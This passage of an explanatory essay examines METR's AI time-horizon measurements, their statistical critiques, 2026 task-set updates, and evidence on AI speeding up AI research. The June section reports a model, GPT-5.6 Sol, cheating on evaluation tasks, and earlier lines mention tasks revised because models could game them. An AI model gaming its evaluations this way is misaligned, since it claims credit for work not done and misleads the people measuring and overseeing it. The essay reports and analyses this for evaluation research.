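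Requiring higher reliability barely changes the slope of the trend, since METR's 80% and 50% horizons doubled at almost the same rate. Ord's model would explain the match, because halving the hazard rate doubles the horizon at every success rate. A stricter requirement does shorten the horizon, which delays the date at which agents become useful for a particular job. Kwa suggests that automation may need a success rate of at least 98% where mistakes are serious and hard to detect. On Ord's figures, that puts such automation more than three years behind the 50% trend.

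### The scale and the fitted curve may mislead

Nguyen and Fithian's curve allows for the nearly flat stretch between two and 30 minutes. It predicted results on unseen tasks better than a strong version of METR's curve on all 12 measures they used. Horizon estimates changed most for models with horizons between two and 15 minutes, and some of those estimates moved outside METR's error bars.

But Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth. They also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's horizons (R² = 0.996). METR's graph may therefore be a good record of general ability at these tasks, even where its units are misleading.

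Those units matter more for tasks longer than 30 hours, where the data Nguyen and Fithian studied stops. They see no reason to assume that difficulty keeps rising at the same rate beyond that point. If the rise slows again, horizons could jump with little improvement in the models, and if it speeds up, horizons could stall while models keep improving. On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reported a METR colleague's suggestion that the calendar time a large team needs might measure the difficulty of very long tasks better, since a team can divide most of them up.

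Even within the measured range, METR had few long tasks. The LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that the frontier time horizon moved from one hour to four during 2025, and that METR's original set had only 14 tasks in that range. The measurements of how long tasks take humans are also noisy. METR estimated that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reported that METR's data listed the easy version of the contributor's task at 18 hours and the hard version at ten.

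Witkin complained that METR's error bars leave out this uncertainty, and predicted that including it would make them enormous. ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty through the whole calculation in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, and the error bars on horizons widened by only 14%.

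Errors that affect all the human times together had a larger effect on the horizons. An error as large as the typical difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to about eight months of progress if horizons double every seven months. Accounting for failed human attempts made horizons 28–47% longer, the opposite of the bias Witkin expected. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's stronger baseliners had taken the harder tasks. If they had, the doubling time could change.

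METR's March 2026 note gives more reason to doubt the most recent part of the trend. When measurements are noisy, the largest ones tend to be overestimates, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than METR's data indicates. Correcting for this lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by roughly 25–40%, but made no substantial difference to models before Claude Opus 4.5. Because the error is substantial only for the newest models, it makes recent growth look faster than it was.

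Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour, and Opus 4.6, a year later, had one of 12 hours, which is a doubling about every three and a half months. With the noise correction and only private tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon falls to five hours and 20 minutes, and the doubling time rises to about five months. The comparison is rough because the Sonnet figure comes from the older task set. It still suggests that the speed-up was real but smaller than in the headline numbers.

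In his January note, Kwa conceded most of what critics say about precision. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of four hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under two hours to over 20, and Kwa had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. He still stood by the long-run doubling time of six to seven months and the straight-line extrapolation to a one-month horizon in about 2030. The reanalyses support him on the doubling time. They undermine the horizon estimates for individual models and, to a lesser degree, the slope of the trend over the last year or two.

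The extrapolation is harder to defend with the same data. Moss fitted four reasonable curves to METR's results and found that they describe the past equally well but give very different forecasts. Kwa himself accepts a good argument that growth will eventually become faster than exponential, because an AI as general as a person should have no upper limit on task length. He noted that in the AI Futures Project's model, changing a single setting for how quickly this shift happens can move the arrival of automated coding from 2028 to 2050.

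## Faster doubling and harder measurement in 2026

In January 2026 METR released TH1.1, a larger task set meant to give firmer estimates for the newest models. It has 228 tasks, up from 170 in TH1. METR added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily game the task. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. But METR had timed people on only five of those 31, one fewer than in TH1, and used estimates for the rest.

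METR re-tested 14 models on the new set. The long-run doubling time stayed the same, while the recent ones became shorter.

| Models included | Doubling time, TH1 | Doubling time, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (95% interval 129 to 211) | 131 days (95% interval 107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The match in the first row only weakly confirms the long-run trend, because METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The doubling time since 2023 fell from about 5.4 months to 4.3 because the estimated horizons of older models went down and those of newer models went up. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% to about three and a half hours. The models themselves had not changed, and METR thinks the new tasks differ slightly in their mix of difficulty, so the choice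 of tasks alone can change the recent doubling time by a fifth.

### Running out of hard tasks

The extra tasks did narrow the error bars for a while. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon with TH1 to 2.3 times with TH1.1. Then in February METR tested Claude Opus 4.6. After the March correction to METR's code, the model's estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explained on Planned Obsolescence that the model had nearly saturated the task set. Locating the 50% point on the curve requires failures as well as successes. When a model fails only a few tasks, a slightly different sample of tasks can move that point far.

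On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its page of current measurements and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, and told readers not to treat the page as a full record of the most capable models. Each evaluation took at least one to two weeks, partly because several people had to review runs that might involve cheating.

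In June, METR couldn't get a firm result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested before, and the time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored those runs. METR (2026) published the first two results below, and R&D World reported the interval for the third.

| How METR scored the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
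|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. The first two differ by a factor of at least 24, which is more than four and a half doublings, or over a year and a half of progress at the since-2023 pace. Counting cheating as failure gives a model no credit for tasks it could have done honestly, while counting it as success gives credit for work the model did not do. METR also suspects that its prompts and the wording of the tasks affect how often models cheat.

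### The November update

On 20 November METR published results from TH2, its third task set. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), which Barnes co-authored, puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Horizons grow about tenfold a year at that pace, compared with 3.3-fold when they double every seven months. TH2 includes tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original set, and some that are more open-ended. The update covers only public models, so it leaves out any stronger ones that companies were using internally.

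A doubling time of 3.6 months falls between the two recent rates from TH1.1, 4.3 months for models since 2023 and 2.9 months for those since 2024. The new result supports the faster pace, but does not by itself show that growth sped up again during 2026. It also depends on estimates of how long the longest tasks would take people. If METR's estimates for those tasks were double the true times, and only the newest models' horizons depended on them, a year of apparent tenfold growth would really be fivefold, and the doubling time would be a little over five months.

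TH2's open-ended tasks test some of the judgement that AI research requires. Models did worse on these than on coding, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article. In one task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. In another, they designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers graded. Designing evaluations is close to METR's own work, and doing it well takes more than passing a set of tests.

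Newsroom America reports that METR staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Yet it also reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing them, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The most likely explanation is that METR's bar is lower than what its researchers would need to use an evaluation. Either way, models have improved at this task, but two ratings a year apart are not enough to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz, another co-author, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

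The way companies train models plausibly explains the gap. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good results, so it works best where a program can check the answer quickly. It may take months to find out whether a choice of research direction was right. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed METR's more creative tests and was not surprised by the weaker results. The 3.6-month figure is therefore best read as a rate for tasks with clear success criteria.

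### Measuring research speed at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, examined AI's effect on the speed of AI research more directly. Anthropic gave METR data on training and computing power, benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal analyses of how much AI speeds up work, and interviews with staff.

METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's AI capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then. The interval was roughly 1.3 to 3 times as fast, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR thought AI doing research work probably caused most of the acceleration. It found no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further.

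The public case rests mainly on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which is published by the research organisation Epoch AI. ECI is another way to handle the problem that models quickly reach the top of any one benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes a statistical method for combining many benchmarks into a single scale. The method uses results from models that have taken several of the same benchmarks to estimate how hard the benchmarks are relative to one another, then gives each model one capability score. Unlike the time horizon, the score does not use human completion times.

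AECI has risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. An earlier estimate, without the latest internal models, was about 1.7 times. Mowshowitz notes that the internal models make it hard to argue that progress was steady apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos, a reading that the public models alone would allow.

A doubling in points gained per year means the rate of progress has doubled only if a point represents the same improvement at the top of the scale as lower down, which is hard to verify. The choice of benchmarks also matters. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in several measures of AI capability and found it in three, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

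METR had other evidence, but said Anthropic had redacted a majority of what METR found most informative, to protect information that could help other AI developers. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and METR and Anthropic's researchers were both very unsure how to combine it. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reported that METR cited no decisive evidence that AI had caused the speed-up. Outsiders can therefore see the speed-up measured on one index, but have to rely largely on METR's judgement to explain it.

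### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated what doubling the rate of progress would imply for researchers' productivity. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. She treats capability as training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so the growth rates of the two add up. If software supplied a share s of earlier progress and compute keeps growing as before, doubling the overall rate requires software to improve 1 + 1/s times as fast. That factor is 3 if s is a half and 2.5 if s is two-thirds. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

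She then assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments contribute equally to software progress:

software progress ∝ labour^(1/2) × experiment compute^(1/2)

Without extra computing power, making software progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more and more labour. Cotra therefore raises her estimate to about ten times the labour, as if each researcher could do ten days' work in one. She says a much higher or lower figure is plausible.

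The uncertainty in METR's estimate alone makes a large difference. If software accounted for half of earlier progress, an overall speed-up of 1.3 times implies 2.6 times the labour, and a speed-up of 3 times implies 25 times the labour, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The equal weighting also matters, because a 2.5-fold gain in software progress implies about six times the labour under it, but less than four times if labour has a 70% weight.

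Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12 times from internal models. This fits her estimate, though the developers in METR's 2025 trial misjudged how much AI helped them. She concludes that Anthropic has probably crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. Anthropic had said it might soon meet this threshold. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

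METR has also begun to test such gains with randomised trials. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study METR published on 30 November, gave participants eight hours to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. They were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or a newer Anthropic model, Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This design avoids asking people how much faster they feel, and nobody has to work without AI. But because it compares two models on one task with a measurable score, it cannot show how much either model helps compared with no AI, or whether it helps people choose what to research.

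A large gain in labour is also different from full automation. In its pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks that are easy to check, mainly because of its strong result on a task that involved speeding up the training of a small language model. METR still thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI R&D, but was uncertain about this.

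### Data from real work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that work inside AI companies shows much shorter horizons than the extrapolations do. He uses figures from an OpenAI blog post about its employees' use of AI and from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. At an 80% success rate, the horizons he extrapolates for matching models are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models available on 1 September, he extrapolates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. This is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so the companies' own horizons are about 12 and nine minutes respectively.

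The two sides of this comparison measure different things. The longer horizons are ECI scores converted into METR's units, not METR's own measurements, and the conversion assumes that a past relationship between the two scales holds for new models. Employees' tasks, unlike METR's, can also depend on knowledge of a project and on what a colleague will accept.

The conversion is unlikely to explain the whole gap. METR measured an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February. If OpenAI's and Google's autumn models would do at least as well on METR's tasks, their horizons are about six to eight times shorter on internal work than on those tasks. The 5- to 18-fold difference between contractors' and maintainers' times on METR's own code could account for all of that gap if OpenAI and Google measured tasks by how long their own staff would take. Adjusting for that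 difference would shrink even Naam's 33-fold and 41-fold gaps to between about twofold and eightfold.

Naam also responds to critics' objections that ECI may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may be well ahead of the companies in his data, and that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. The last objection could matter a lot, since no model could exceed 80% success if a fifth of the tasks were impossible.

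Evidence from Epoch AI weakens the idea that Anthropic's models are an exception. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest ECI scores. This result does not depend on converting scores to time horizons, and it supports Naam's view that benchmark scores overstate how well models do ordinary work.

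Naam's claim about growth is more important for forecasts, because at 3.6 months per doubling, even a constant 33-fold gap delays a milestone by only about a year and a half. Naam says that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. With a 3.6-month doubling time, the horizon would have slightly more than doubled over those four months. If the slower growth continues, the gap will widen and forecasts based on METR's trend will be too early for real work. Four months is a short period, though, and employees may give models harder tasks as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress.
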